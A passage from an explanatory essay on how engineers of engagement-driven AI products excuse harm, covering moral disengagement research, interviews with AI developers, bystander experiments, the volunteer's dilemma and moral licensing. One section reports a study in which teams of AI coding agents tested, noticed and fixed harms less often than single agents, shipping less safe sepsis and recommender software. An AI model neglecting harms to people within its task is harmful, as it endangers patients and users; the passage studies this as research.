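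An engineer can also disregard or distort the consequences, for example by saying, "It's one message, and nobody in the test complained." This is easiest when the harm happens far away or out of sight. A product team may never meet a user whose sleep the feature has ruined, and it sees that user mainly as a longer session in its data. At Volkswagen, engine developers who had helped cheat on emissions tests played down the damage done by nitrogen oxides and pointed out that efficient diesel engines could help limit climate change.

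The last two mechanisms concern the victim. Dehumanisation means seeing people as less than fully human, so that their suffering doesn't count. In a product team it would probably be mild, such as a remark that "that segment will tap anything." Attribution of blame means holding victims responsible for the harm they suffer, as in "They can turn it off. Nobody is forcing them to stay up."

The replies don't fit together very well. An engineer can't consistently say that the feature matters greatly to lonely users and that it hardly affects anyone. If one message is enough to comfort a lonely person at midnight, it is enough to keep that person awake. Each reply might be reasonable alone, but when the same person gives several that can't all be true, it is fair to suspect that the person settled on the conclusion first and found the reasons afterward.

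Other researchers have added to this list appeals to the law ("Legal approved it"), attacks on the critic's own record, and taking other people's silence as approval ("The safety team saw the plan and didn't object"). All three would be easy to use in a company that sends each launch through a series of reviews.

### How psychologists measure it

Bandura and three colleagues published a questionnaire in 1996 with 32 statements, four for each mechanism. One statement was that small lies are all right because they do no real harm. A single statistical factor could account for the answers to all 32, so people who accept one kind of excuse tend to accept the others. A researcher therefore can't learn much from a high score about which excuse a person would use.

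Most workplace research now uses either a 2008 scale by Detert and colleagues or a 2012 scale by Celia Moore and colleagues. The short form of Moore's scale has eight statements, one per mechanism, and people rate how far they agree with each. One statement is that people can't be blamed for technically wrong acts when all their friends do the same. Moore and her colleagues wrote the statements to suit any setting, so an accountant and a software engineer can answer the same form.

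This makes the scale convenient, but it measures a trait, a general readiness to accept excuses, whereas Bandura described a process, something a person does to excuse a particular act. The difference matters here because a trait suggests that harm comes from unusually bad people, while the process is supposed to explain how ordinary, decent people do harm. Of 56 business ethics studies that Newman and colleagues had gathered for a 2019 review, 16 left it unclear whether they were about the trait or the process. Bandura objected in 2018 that moral disengagement is "not a character trait" and that some published studies used faulty measures.

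### What the meta-analysis found

The best summary of the workplace evidence is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, found that moral disengagement correlated positively with workplace misconduct and the intention to quit, and negatively with task performance and voluntary help to colleagues and the organisation. It still helped to predict these outcomes after the researchers accounted for narcissism, psychopathy and similar traits, so it isn't just another name for those traits.

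Ogunfowora and co-authors compared studies that treated disengagement as a trait with those that treated it as a temporary state, and found no significant difference in the strength of its link with misconduct. This makes the trait problem less of a concern. They also found a stronger link for euphemism than for moral justification or diffusion of responsibility, but called that conclusion preliminary because they had few studies.

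The pooled data fit Bandura's prediction of how moral disengagement leads to misconduct. People who disengaged more were less aware of moral issues, judged wrongdoing less severely and expected to feel less guilt, and these differences statistically accounted for part of the link between disengagement and misconduct. The finding about awareness makes disengagement harder to distinguish from fading. Disengagement may sometimes lead to fading. An engineer may at first notice a harm and excuse it, then stop noticing it after using the same excuse through a dozen launches.

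After misconduct, however, people high in disengagement reported more guilt and shame. Excuses may work beforehand but fail once the damage is plain. A simpler possible explanation is that people who behave worse have more to feel guilty about.

Abusive managers and office politics were also associated with much more disengagement, while ethical leadership and fair treatment were relatively weak deterrents. A principled chief executive may therefore struggle to offset a bullying manager's effect on a product team.

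### What correlations between self-reports leave open

In much of this research, people report both what they think of excuses and what they have done wrong. Some people are more willing than others to admit unflattering things, and that alone can produce a correlation between the two answers. If scores on two questionnaires each correlate 0.5 with this willingness and are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with each other, even if excuses have no effect on behaviour. Past behaviour can also influence answers about excuses, since someone who has recently taken credit for a colleague's idea has a motive to agree that doing so is not serious.

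A correlation doesn't show which way the cause runs either. Excuses may lead to misconduct, misconduct may lead people to look for excuses, or a bad workplace may produce both. Following the same people over time helps. *Withstanding moral disengagement* (Fida, Paciello and colleagues, 2023) treats disengagement as a key part of how misconduct at work becomes routine, with earlier misconduct encouraging excuses that make further misconduct easier. In the study, earlier misconduct did not carry over into later misconduct among employees who were highly confident that they could keep to their own standards. This is better evidence than a single survey, though a lasting cause such as a brutal manager could still explain the whole sequence.

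The bigger difficulty in applying these studies to engagement-driven AI is that they cover workplace misconduct, which usually means things an employer forbids, such as theft or false expense claims. The engineer who builds the good-night message breaks no company rule and may get a bonus for it. In the meta-analysis, moral disengagement was associated with poor task performance, whereas a team that raises the share of returning users performs well by its employer's measure. People who excuse stealing from a company may be quite different from people who excuse what they do on its behalf.

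### What developers of medical AI said

Direct evidence about people who build AI is scarce. Fantus, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*, note that far less is known about how medical AI developers deal with ethical problems than about the views of clinicians, patients and health system leaders. The most useful study so far also comes from medicine. Between July 2019 and July 2020, Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022), in *Not in my AI*, interviewed 40 people for about an hour each. All of them worked on machine-learning tools that make predictions for health care, such as which patients need attention. Most worked for health care software firms, and 16 were senior managers.

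The interviewers asked about the products' benefits and harms and about regulation, but did not ask directly who was responsible for preventing harm, so participants' comments on that subject were unprompted. A fuller analysis of the same interviews, published in 2024, found that 28 participants (70%) said something that showed moral engagement. In most of these statements the speaker was aware of a moral issue, but only some went on to accept responsibility or describe a chance to act.

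Other statements played down the risk or the developer's responsibility for it. Nichol and colleagues sorted them into eight categories, which differ from Bandura's eight. The last column of the table roughly matches the two sets, a comparison Nichol and colleagues did not make.

| Category | What a developer argued | Nearest of Bandura's mechanisms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No difference | Leaked financial data can ruin a life more thoroughly than leaked health data | Advantageous comparison |
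| Status quo is worse | A doctor deciding on gut feeling is scarier than a computer | Advantageous comparison |
| Risks justified by benefits | Machine learning has harmed minorities, but it has so much to offer medicine | Moral justification |
| Not in my AI | Bias is more of a problem for other kinds of technology | Minimising consequences |
| Machine learning doesn't make decisions | The tool only points, and the clinician decides | Displacement of responsibility |
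| Off-label use | Harm depends on the motives of the people who use the product | Displacement of responsibility |
| Not my job | Someone with different expertise would have to consider that | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Regulation prevents harms | Federal law already forbids the misuse | Displacement of responsibility |

None of the published examples blames or belittles a patient. That may be because developers of medical tools can pass responsibility to the doctor or insurer who stands between them and the patient. A companion app has nobody between the developer and the user. If its engineers say that the software doesn't make decisions, only the user can have made them, so the argument that medical developers use to displace responsibility becomes a way of blaming the victim.

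The developers who spoke of their own responsibility were often specific about it. One had worked on software that scores insurance claims and pays those above a threshold, which someone has to choose. A low threshold pays some claims it shouldn't, and a high one denies some valid claims. The developer said that the clients didn't really understand this choice, so the data scientist had to make it. The developer also said they would rather see people's claims paid than denied. Setting the threshold gives an engineer real power over who gets hurt, and setting the weights in a recommendation feed gives engineers similar power.

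Few of the developers described doing anything to prevent harm, and Nichol and colleagues suggest that they may not have known how or may have felt unable to. One talked about the misuse of such tools with resignation, saying "a company's gonna do what a company's gonna do". We can't tell from an interview whether that was an excuse or an accurate description of the developer's position.

The study also can't show what went on in anyone's mind at work. Nichol and colleagues say the statements they collected resemble those Bandura described, but they explicitly don't claim that his mechanism was operating in the people they interviewed. Of the 76 people they approached, 36 did not take part, and those may have been the ones least comfortable with the subject. Medical software also differs from a companion app, because a diagnostic tool mostly hurts people when it makes a mistake, while the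 good-night message can hurt them when it works as the team intended.

### Excuses and professional identity

Griffin, Green and Welie (2025) treat developers' justifications as a problem of ethics as well as psychology in *Excuses, excuses*. They argue that AI developers are central to the business but marginal as moral agents, and that nothing justifies their marginal moral role. They draw on Arthur Applbaum's work on how far a professional adversary role, such as a lawyer's, can excuse acts that would otherwise be wrong. They also use the political theorist Dennis Thompson's "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for what a large group has produced.

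According to Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame*, a news summary of the article, Griffin and her co-authors identify and answer four excuses. Some developers say they are answerable only for the use they intended; the reply is that they should at least design against any misuse they can foresee. Others plead ignorance, though the people who select and refine the data are well placed to guess what may go wrong. Others say the company compelled them, which overlooks their discretion in setting parameters and thresholds. The last excuse is that the harm was inevitable, and Griffin and her co-authors reply that being sure of a harm is a reason to prepare for it.

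The reply about compulsion is the weakest. The insurance developer's case shows that an engineer can have real discretion over a threshold, but setting a threshold is different from deciding whether to launch. An engineer might be free to make the good-night message appear once an evening instead of three times, yet have no say over whether the app sends it at all. It seems reasonable to hold that engineer responsible for how often the message appears, but not for the decision to send it.

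Lack of intent is a weaker excuse when the product is built for engagement. A developer of hospital software can honestly say that nobody meant the tool to deny care, but the engineer who wrote the good-night message meant it to keep people talking. The engineer didn't intend the lost sleep, but it follows directly from the longer conversation.

The more original part of Griffin and co-authors' argument explains why developers find excuses so easy to keep. It draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea that people can act as moral agents at work only if they think of themselves as more than their role, answer to a community for their choices, and have surroundings that allow them to act. Griffin and co-authors conclude from 12 earlier studies that many developers meet only the first condition. Griffin makes the same point in Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, an interview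 about her doctoral research, for which she spoke to more than 40 developers. She says that colleagues at conferences examine a model's technical merits but attach no prestige to its ethics. She adds that companies benefit from treating developers as "code monkeys", and that because society doesn't take developers seriously as moral actors, they needn't take themselves seriously either.

If this is right, excuses last because nobody challenges them, and developers who have trusted colleagues to argue with should make fewer excuses. This prediction is plausible and testable. But the Big Four auditors gave slanted estimates despite their professional standing, so such standing offers less protection than the comparison with doctors and lawyers might suggest.

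In *AI virtues*, the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff (2020) lists moral disengagement, along with implicit bias and self-serving bias, among the psychological forces that keep AI practitioners from acting on their principles. He looks for the remedy in character and recommends prudence, meaning enough self-knowledge to notice these tendencies in oneself. His evidence comes from general psychology, not from studies of AI teams, and noticing an excuse helps only people who want to stop using it.

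He also observes that the ethics principles companies stress most often, such as fairness, privacy and explainability, address problems for which engineers already have many technical solutions. Ethics programmes can therefore end up endorsing what companies were already doing. A companion app could pass a review on all three principles and still send the good-night message, and the team could then cite the review as a reason not to worry.

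### Whether the excuse comes before the act

Many psychologists doubt that moral reasoning causes much behaviour. In an influential 2001 article, Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually judge by intuition and reason afterwards to justify themselves. If engineers behave this way, the team ships the good-night message because it raises a metric, justifies it later by talking about lonely people, and would have shipped it even without that excuse.

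The experiment that seems most relevant doesn't settle this. In *A Multi-Functional View of Moral Disengagement*, Tillman, Gonzalez and colleagues (2018) asked 182 business students to imagine that a drunk friend phoned for a lift the night before an exam. In one version, the student turned the friend down after thinking that the friend could get home safely. The students explained why they had acted that way, then learned what had happened to the friend. The researchers concluded that people disengage in order to do the wrong thing, feel guilt or shame when they learn the consequences, and disengage again in order to cope. The account of how people react to the consequences is fairly convincing. But the experiment doesn't convincingly show that people disengage in order to do the wrong thing, because the scenario specified the students' decision and even supplied an excuse.

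A better experiment would challenge the excuse before the decision. Researchers could give every team the same proposal for a good-night message and show half the teams evidence that it doesn't relieve loneliness. If that justification affects the decision, fewer of the informed teams should ship the message. Otherwise, both groups should ship it at the same rate, and the informed teams should give new reasons.

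The question of order matters less for product teams, though, because they make release decisions repeatedly. An excuse that a team invents after the March release is available when it plans the April one, and the people who invented it now have a record to defend. The excuse could therefore help to cause later launches even if it played no part in the first. This is much like the cycle that Fida and colleagues describe.

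### When the justification may be right

The other main objection is that the theory can be circular. Calling a justification "disengagement" implies that the act was wrong by the person's own standards and that the person is avoiding that fact. But moral principles conflict, and people often have to break one to honour another. Dahl and Waltzer (2018), in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, give the example of lying. Children and adults believe in honesty, but most also think that a lie is sometimes permissible. Someone who lies to protect a friend has put one principle above another, and hasn't necessarily disengaged from their moral standards. Dahl and Waltzer also disagree with Haidt, because they think reasoning about principles is central to how people decide. The two objections therefore can't easily both be right.

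In the medical interviews, one developer had raised a possible misuse with the company, which discussed it and went ahead because federal law already prohibited that misuse. Nichol and colleagues classed the statement as disengagement, but relying on the law may have been sensible if it was clear and enforced. Similarly, the claim that doctors' gut decisions are worse than a computer's predictions is true of some tools and false of others, and a researcher can't tell which from the sentence alone. Because the categories describe the form of an argument and not its accuracy, the study can't show how many of these developers were deceiving themselves.

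The questionnaires avoid some of this trouble because they cover acts that most people condemn, such as lying and mistreating others. Engagement features are harder to judge because reasonable people disagree about whether they are wrong. Studies of AI companions have found both relief from loneliness and declining well-being. An engineer who believes the good-night message helps people may simply have read different evidence than the colleague who objects.

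An outsider can still get some evidence of whether a justification is sincere by looking at how people treat the facts it depends on. Someone who sincerely thinks the message comforts lonely users will want to know whether it does, and will change the feature if it doesn't, while someone who needs the belief will avoid studying the question or find another justification when the results arrive. Another sign is whether people apply a principle when it goes against their own interests. The argument that adults should be free to choose supports keeping the message for users who want it, but it equally supports telling them what the message is for and letting them turn it off with one tap. A team that accepts the first conclusion but resists the second because sessions would get shorter is not acting out of respect for its users' freedom.

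## Diffusion of responsibility: how large teams leave harm to no one

An engineer who says "I only wrote the timer" may be making an excuse, but may also have honestly expected a colleague to deal with the harm. Psychologists have tested this diffusion of responsibility for more than half a century, though mostly on groups of strangers in emergencies, which a product team only partly resembles.

### Bystanders in the laboratory and on the street

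In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched a man stab Kitty Genovese to death and that none of them had called the police during the attack. Later researchers questioned this account, but it led two psychologists to ask whether the presence of other witnesses had made each person less likely to help.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each student alone in a room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to discuss personal problems over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One said he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he seemed to have one, choking and asking for help until his microphone went dead. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what any other listener was doing. The researchers varied how many other people the student believed were listening, and timed how long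 he or she took to leave the room and tell someone.

| Other listeners, besides the student | Students tested | Reported before the microphone went dead | Average time to report | Chance of at least one report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, which showed they weren't indifferent. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided about helping when the experiment ended. Personality measures, including one of social responsibility, did not predict who would help. Students in the larger groups said that the other listeners had made no difference to them, which suggests that people can't reliably report this effect in themselves.

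The last column applies a formula from the same article, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the chance that one listener reports the seizure and n is the number of listeners. If listeners act independently, five hesitant people are about as likely to produce a report as one person who feels solely responsible, but they take longer. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had gone for help, while nobody in a group of five would have. Delay matters for a product too, because a warning that arrives a week after launch can't prevent the launch.

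Thirteen students is a very small group, but later work supports the basic result. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 effects from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller when people saw the situation as dangerous, when the risk to the helper was physical, and when the bystanders weren't strangers. In one of Fischer's earlier experiments, reported in The Psychologist, a skinny man became aggressive towards a woman, and 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those with a companion. When the man was large, and so more dangerous, the figures were 44% and 40%. But the companion had shrugged and said they didn't want to get involved, so some participants may have copied the companion rather than left the job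 to someone else.

Evidence from real street conflicts is more encouraging. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined security camera footage of 219 conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10%. However, the researchers counted calming gestures as intervention, and the cameras covered city centres where many people had probably been drinking. They also did not test whether each person was less likely to intervene in a larger crowd.

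The three studies are therefore compatible. Each person may be less likely to act in a crowd even though someone in the crowd still does, as long as people recognise the emergency and one person can make a difference.

Product harms often meet neither condition. A few extra cases of distress in a table are much harder to recognise as an emergency than a fist fight, and the person who raises them risks an awkward meeting or a poor review rather than physical injury. Colleagues on a small team know one another, which should weaken the effect. People in different departments are more like the students in separate rooms, since they know others can see the same figures but don't know what anyone is doing about them.

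### The volunteer's dilemma

Diffusion can arise without any failure of character or attention, among people who all want the harm dealt with but would each prefer that someone else do it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this in 1985 as a game he called the volunteer's dilemma. *Let George Do It*, a paper on the game, gives the rules: players choose at the same time whether to act, everyone benefits if at least one does, and only those who act bear the burden.

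Suppose n engineers have each noticed that a chatbot is making some users worse. An engineer who raises the problem loses c, which might be an evening spent writing it up and some goodwill. If at least one engineer speaks up, each of them gains b, the value they put on fixing the problem. Assume b is larger than c, so an engineer working alone would always speak up.

An engineer who speaks up is sure of b − c. One who stays silent gets b if somebody else speaks and nothing otherwise. If each person stays silent with probability q, the chance that all n − 1 others are silent is qⁿ⁻¹, and silence is worth b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, speaking and silence must be equally attractive, because otherwise everyone would choose the better one. So b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), which gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b. The chance that all n engineers stay silent is then

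qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If speaking up costs a fifth of what each engineer would gain, c/b is 0.2, and the results are as follows.

| Engineers who noticed | Chance that a given engineer speaks | Chance that no one speaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | just under 20% |

Most of the increase in the chance of total silence occurs by the time ten people have noticed a problem, and that chance never rises above c/b, however many more notice. The burden of speaking up matters at least as much as the size of the group. If a company cut that burden to a quarter, the chance that all ten engineers stay silent would fall from 17% to under 4%, about the same as if only two had noticed and the burden were unchanged.

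The game also has equilibria in which one particular engineer always speaks up and the others rely on that person to do so. In these equilibria no harm goes unreported, but the engineers need some way to agree on who that person is. This is the basic case for giving each harm a named owner, ideally one with the power to halt a launch.

Experiments support the prediction that each person helps less in a larger group better than the prediction that those in need end up worse off. Campos-Mercade, in *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, found that people in larger groups helped later and less often, but those in need got help sooner and more often. A mixture of selfish and altruistic people can explain this, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who will act whatever the others do. In *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, an experiment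 on giving money, people also gave less when others could give, but the recipients ended up better off. Large teams may therefore depend heavily on a few people who will act against harm even when their colleagues don't, and a company that gradually discourages those people would lose this advantage of size.

The game leaves out several things that matter in a company. Engineers can talk to each other before they choose. They also have to notice the harm, and someone who no longer sees the moral side of a decision puts no value on fixing it. Above all, one volunteer is enough in the game, while in a company a manager can hear the objection and ship anyway. If an objection has only a one-in-five chance of working and c/b is 0.2, even a lone engineer can expect no net gain from speaking. That silence looks like diffusion from outside, but it comes from a lack of power. Diffusion also can't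 explain the launch of OpenAI's April 2025 update, at least at the last step, because the Model Behavior team did object.

### Diffusion, displacement and many hands

People use "diffusion of responsibility" loosely for three different problems. In the strict sense, diffusion happens when several people of roughly equal standing could each act, and each leaves it to the others. Displacement, which means shifting responsibility onto a boss or a customer, can happen with just one engineer and one manager.

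In the problem of many hands, many people contribute to a harm, but no one's contribution is enough to cause it. Dennis Thompson described it among government officials in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. The problem can arise even if everyone is conscientious about their own work.

A hypothetical companion app shows all three. It has five groups of staff:

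- Data staff choose old conversations for training and favour long ones, which contain more text.
- Training staff adjust the model towards replies that users rated highly.
- Ranking staff have the model write several replies and send the one most likely to get an answer.
- Policy staff write the rules on what the chatbot must not say, including anything that encourages self-harm.
- Growth staff send a late-evening notification that quotes the user's last conversation.

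A user who has begun to believe that his neighbours are spying on him has long, agreeable conversations about it with a chatbot. None of the conversations breaks a rule, and a notification brings him back at an hour when he might have gone to sleep.

The many-hands problem here is partly arithmetic. Suppose the data, training, ranking and growth groups each make a change that raises the rate of possible psychosis or mania by 30%, and the effects multiply. Together the changes raise the rate by a factor of 1.3⁴, or nearly threefold, from 0.07% of users to 0.2%. Without any one of them, the rate would still have more than doubled, so each group can truthfully say that it did not cause most of the increase. Each group's own A/B test, with 40,000 users per version, would probably fail to detect its 30% increase. Nobody is responsible for running a single test of all four changes against the old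 app, which at the same size would show about 80 cases against 28, a gap far too large to be chance.

Responsibility diffuses when a support worker posts several alarming messages from users in a channel that all five groups read. Any group could open an investigation, but each assumes that another already has. When someone finally asks about the messages, staff displace responsibility onto others. The growth manager says executives set the target for daily users, the ranking engineer says policy approved the replies, and the policy staff say users accepted the terms.

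The remedies differ too. The company can deal with the ignored messages by deciding in advance who must investigate them. That may do little about displacement, because people can shift responsibility to the investigator by saying "Safety looked at it." The problem of many hands requires someone to examine the combined product. *What's my role?* (2024), which models responsibility for AI in safety-critical systems, cites Thompson's proposal to add oversight bodies and give conflicting responsibilities to different people. In the companion app, the manager who is accountable for daily users would then not also decide whether the combined test is worth running.

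### Where AI practitioners put responsibility

People who build AI often displace responsibility onto others when researchers ask them about it. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from companies, the public sector and universities. All considered ethics an important part of their work. They assigned responsibility to lawmakers, their organisations, clients, users and even the machines, and accepted a share themselves.

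One practitioner said that his firm advised its clients and wouldn't break the law for them, but "ultimately, it's up to the client". Another relied on the standards of what he called a "highly, highly ethical company", though he couldn't remember its motto. A private-sector practitioner described data scientists who are told to maximise engagement and retention, or to make a game as addictive as possible, and who get no moral guidance from senior management.

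Orr and Davis found that the clients had the power and the practitioners had the technical knowledge, which makes it easy for each to shift responsibility to the other. A practitioner can say that the client chose the goal, and a client who doesn't understand the model can say that the practitioner chose the method. One participant said that someone is always "telling you what to do, not how to do it", and the choice of method can easily cause harm.

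For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers consistently acknowledged possible harms but nearly always thought someone outside their immediate team should deal with them. Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts that developers can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but developers also learn from it to treat whatever lies beyond their own part as somebody else's concern.

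The engineers placed responsibility on others, whatever stage of development they worked on. One who worked on general tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer used it to make gun barrels. Another, who built demonstrations of machine translation, expected the next engineer to know about bias and thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead whose software went directly to clients was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users. The translation engineer's remarks sounded to the interviewers like statements of fact rather than attempts to escape blame. If so, moral disengagement may be the wrong description, because he felt no guilt that he needed to argue away.

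Some of the same engineers thought differently when they stepped outside their role. One found it hard to deny a connection when acquaintances asked whether his work helped drones to kill people. Another watched footage of garment workers who worked from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and realised that her team's software would record their breaks as idleness. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Colleagues who worked only on the model might not have seen the people it affected.

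Developers interviewed earlier for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) showed a similar pattern. They felt some commitment to preventing harm but left the main responsibility to users. They thought of harm mainly as physical, which would exclude emotional dependence on a chatbot. But one developer who worked on health care felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users.

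More recent work describes how responsibility also diffuses between organisations. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which poor records make a failure hard to trace and each company can plausibly blame another. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers may withhold what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when components interact. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes a similar problem inside a single organisation, where shared roles and layers of management can leave nobody answerable. These works explain how gaps in responsibility arise, but evidence about engineers' own thinking remains thin. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still relies on Widder and Nafus's 27 interviews to show that modularity lets people ignore harms elsewhere in the chain.

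When practitioners say in the interviews where responsibility lies, they mostly displace it. The interviews don't show diffusion in Darley and Latané's sense, because neither Orr and Davis nor Widder and Nafus compared people working alone with people working in groups. Asking the engineers directly might not have helped, because the students in the seizure experiment denied an effect that was plain in their behaviour.

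The findings also fit some AI products better than others. Widder and Nafus were mainly concerned with engineers who work at a distance from the finished product, as happens when a companion app runs on another company's model, the way Replika once ran on OpenAI's. When one company builds both the model and the app, its engineers can ask the other team how people use the product, so they have less excuse for not knowing.

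### Naming a safety lead in teams of AI agents

Researchers can't easily repeat the same product launch hundreds of times with differently organized human teams, but they can with AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by itself. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The comparison was repeated with five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs of each arrangement per model.

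In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice. In the other task, they built a news recommender that was supposed to attract views while keeping misinformation to 5% of its recommendations. These goals also conflicted, because the most popular articles were mostly false.

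Teams generally produced less safe software than single agents. The researchers then tried several changes to the team, including a group chat, a written safety specification, and a designated safety lead who was responsible for the whole system and could edit anyone's files. The table shows how much each change raised the safety score over the ordinary team's, averaged over the models. The score is the percentage of sepsis cases caught or the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

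| Arrangement | Sepsis software | News recommender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |
| Team with group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

On the sepsis task, having a safety lead brought the average team up to the level of a single agent. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, which gives companies some reason to doubt that making safety everyone's job is enough. Srinivasan and colleagues also had a model read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams tested the complete software less often, found harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. These behaviours accounted statistically for about three quarters of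 the lead's benefit. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours, so the evidence that the lead helped is stronger than the evidence that these behaviours explain how.

The recommender is much closer to an engagement-driven product, and there the lead alone made almost no difference. One likely reason is that the agents rarely noticed the problem, and an owner can't do much about a harm that nobody has found. In the ordinary team, at least one agent discovered harm in about 27% of sepsis runs but only 7% of recommender runs.

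Even the sepsis result doesn't show that naming someone responsible for harm is enough, because the safety lead also had the power to change anyone's work, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A human safety lead with the title but not the power might achieve far less.

AI agents are weak evidence about people. They have no salary, promotion or friendships to lose by objecting, so they largely lack the personal loss that deters people from speaking up in the volunteer's dilemma. An agent that ignores a problem outside its assigned task may just be following its instructions, as its developer trained it to do. Nine copies of one model also lack the variety of a human team, where one unusually stubborn person can speak up when the rest stay silent. Because language models learn from human writing, any resemblance to human bystanders may be partly imitation, which would not be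 independent support for the theory.

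## Moral licensing: whether good deeds excuse later bad ones

Moral licensing is the idea that people who have done something good then feel freer to do something doubtful. If this happens, appointing a safety lead or writing a safety document could backfire. However, much of the experimental support for moral licensing has not held up.

Psychologists have proposed two ways licensing could work. In one, a good deed earns moral credits, which people can use to excuse a later deed they know is bad. In the other, a good record gives people moral credentials, which make a doubtful act look innocent. Suppose the team behind the hypothetical companion app has just added a reminder to take a break and is considering the "good night" reply that keeps users talking. An engineer relying on credits might say, "It's a bit pushy, but we've earned one." An engineer relying on credentials might say, "We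 built the break reminder. We're not the kind of people who manipulate users."

### Monin and Miller's experiments

The idea of credentials comes from three experiments with Princeton students. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, Monin and Miller (2001) tested whether people who had shown they weren't prejudiced would then express a preference that might look prejudiced.

In the first experiment, students judged five statements about women right or wrong. One group read claims about "most women", such as that most women are not really smart, and rejected an average of 4.15 of the five. Another group read the same claims about "some women", which are harder to reject, and rejected an average of 2.49. Both groups then imagined running a cement company and said whether a man or a woman would be better suited to a job negotiating with builders. A third group did only this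 second task.

In the second experiment, students first chose among five applicants for a consulting job. One applicant was clearly the best, and the researchers varied whether that person was a white woman, a Black man or a white man. The students then answered the cement question or a similar one about hiring a police officer into a unit with racist members. The third experiment repeated the race version, but some students gave their second answer to a new experimenter who seemed not to know about their first. The table shows how strongly each group favoured a man or a white person on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference.

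| Experiment | What students did first | Students | Average preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Judged claims about "most women" | 60 | 4.8 |
| 1 | Judged claims about "some women" | 59 | 4.3 |
| 1 | Nothing | 81 | 4.5 |
| 2 | Saw a woman or a Black man as the best applicant | 71 | 4.8 |
| 2 | Saw a white man as the best applicant | 61 | 4.4 |
| 3 | Saw a Black man as the best applicant, same experimenter throughout | 30 in all three groups | 4.9 |
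| 3 | Saw a Black man as the best applicant, new experimenter | | 4.8 |
| 3 | Saw a white man as the best applicant, same experimenter throughout | | 4.2 |

Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by reassuring people about themselves, because the effect seemed to occur even when the second experimenter didn't know about the credentials. In the first experiment, though, only the men showed the effect.

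Choosing the best-qualified applicant is hardly a good deed, and Monin and Miller were struck that "a molehill's worth of goodwill" seemed to be enough to license later bad behavior. If they are right, a protective feature that took little effort could license a product team as well as one that took a lot.

The experiments had few participants for the size of effect that later researchers reported. Researchers usually express that size as d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If d is 0.3, a randomly chosen person from the licensed group will behave worse than one from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if licensing doesn't exist. With the 80% power and 5% significance used earlier for A/B tests, a study needs about 15.7 ÷ d² people in each group, or about 175 when d is 0.3.

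Monin and Miller's main comparisons had about 60 people per group in the first experiment, groups of 61 and 71 in the second, and about 10 people per group in the third. If the true effect size (d) was 0.3, the chance that all three would reach significance was roughly 2%. So either licensing affected these students much more strongly than that, or the results were partly due to luck.

### How the evidence weakened

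In 2015, Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 studies of moral licensing and estimated an average effect of d = 0.31. The studies had 7,397 participants in total, or about 40 per group in a simple two-group design, so most were too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

Small studies are especially vulnerable to publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish significant results and of researchers not to submit the others. Suppose licensing doesn't exist and 200 laboratories each test it with 40 people per group. About five of them will find significant licensing by chance. With so few people, a result must have a d of at least about 0.45 to be significant. If only those five studies are published, anyone who averages them will find a large effect where there is none.

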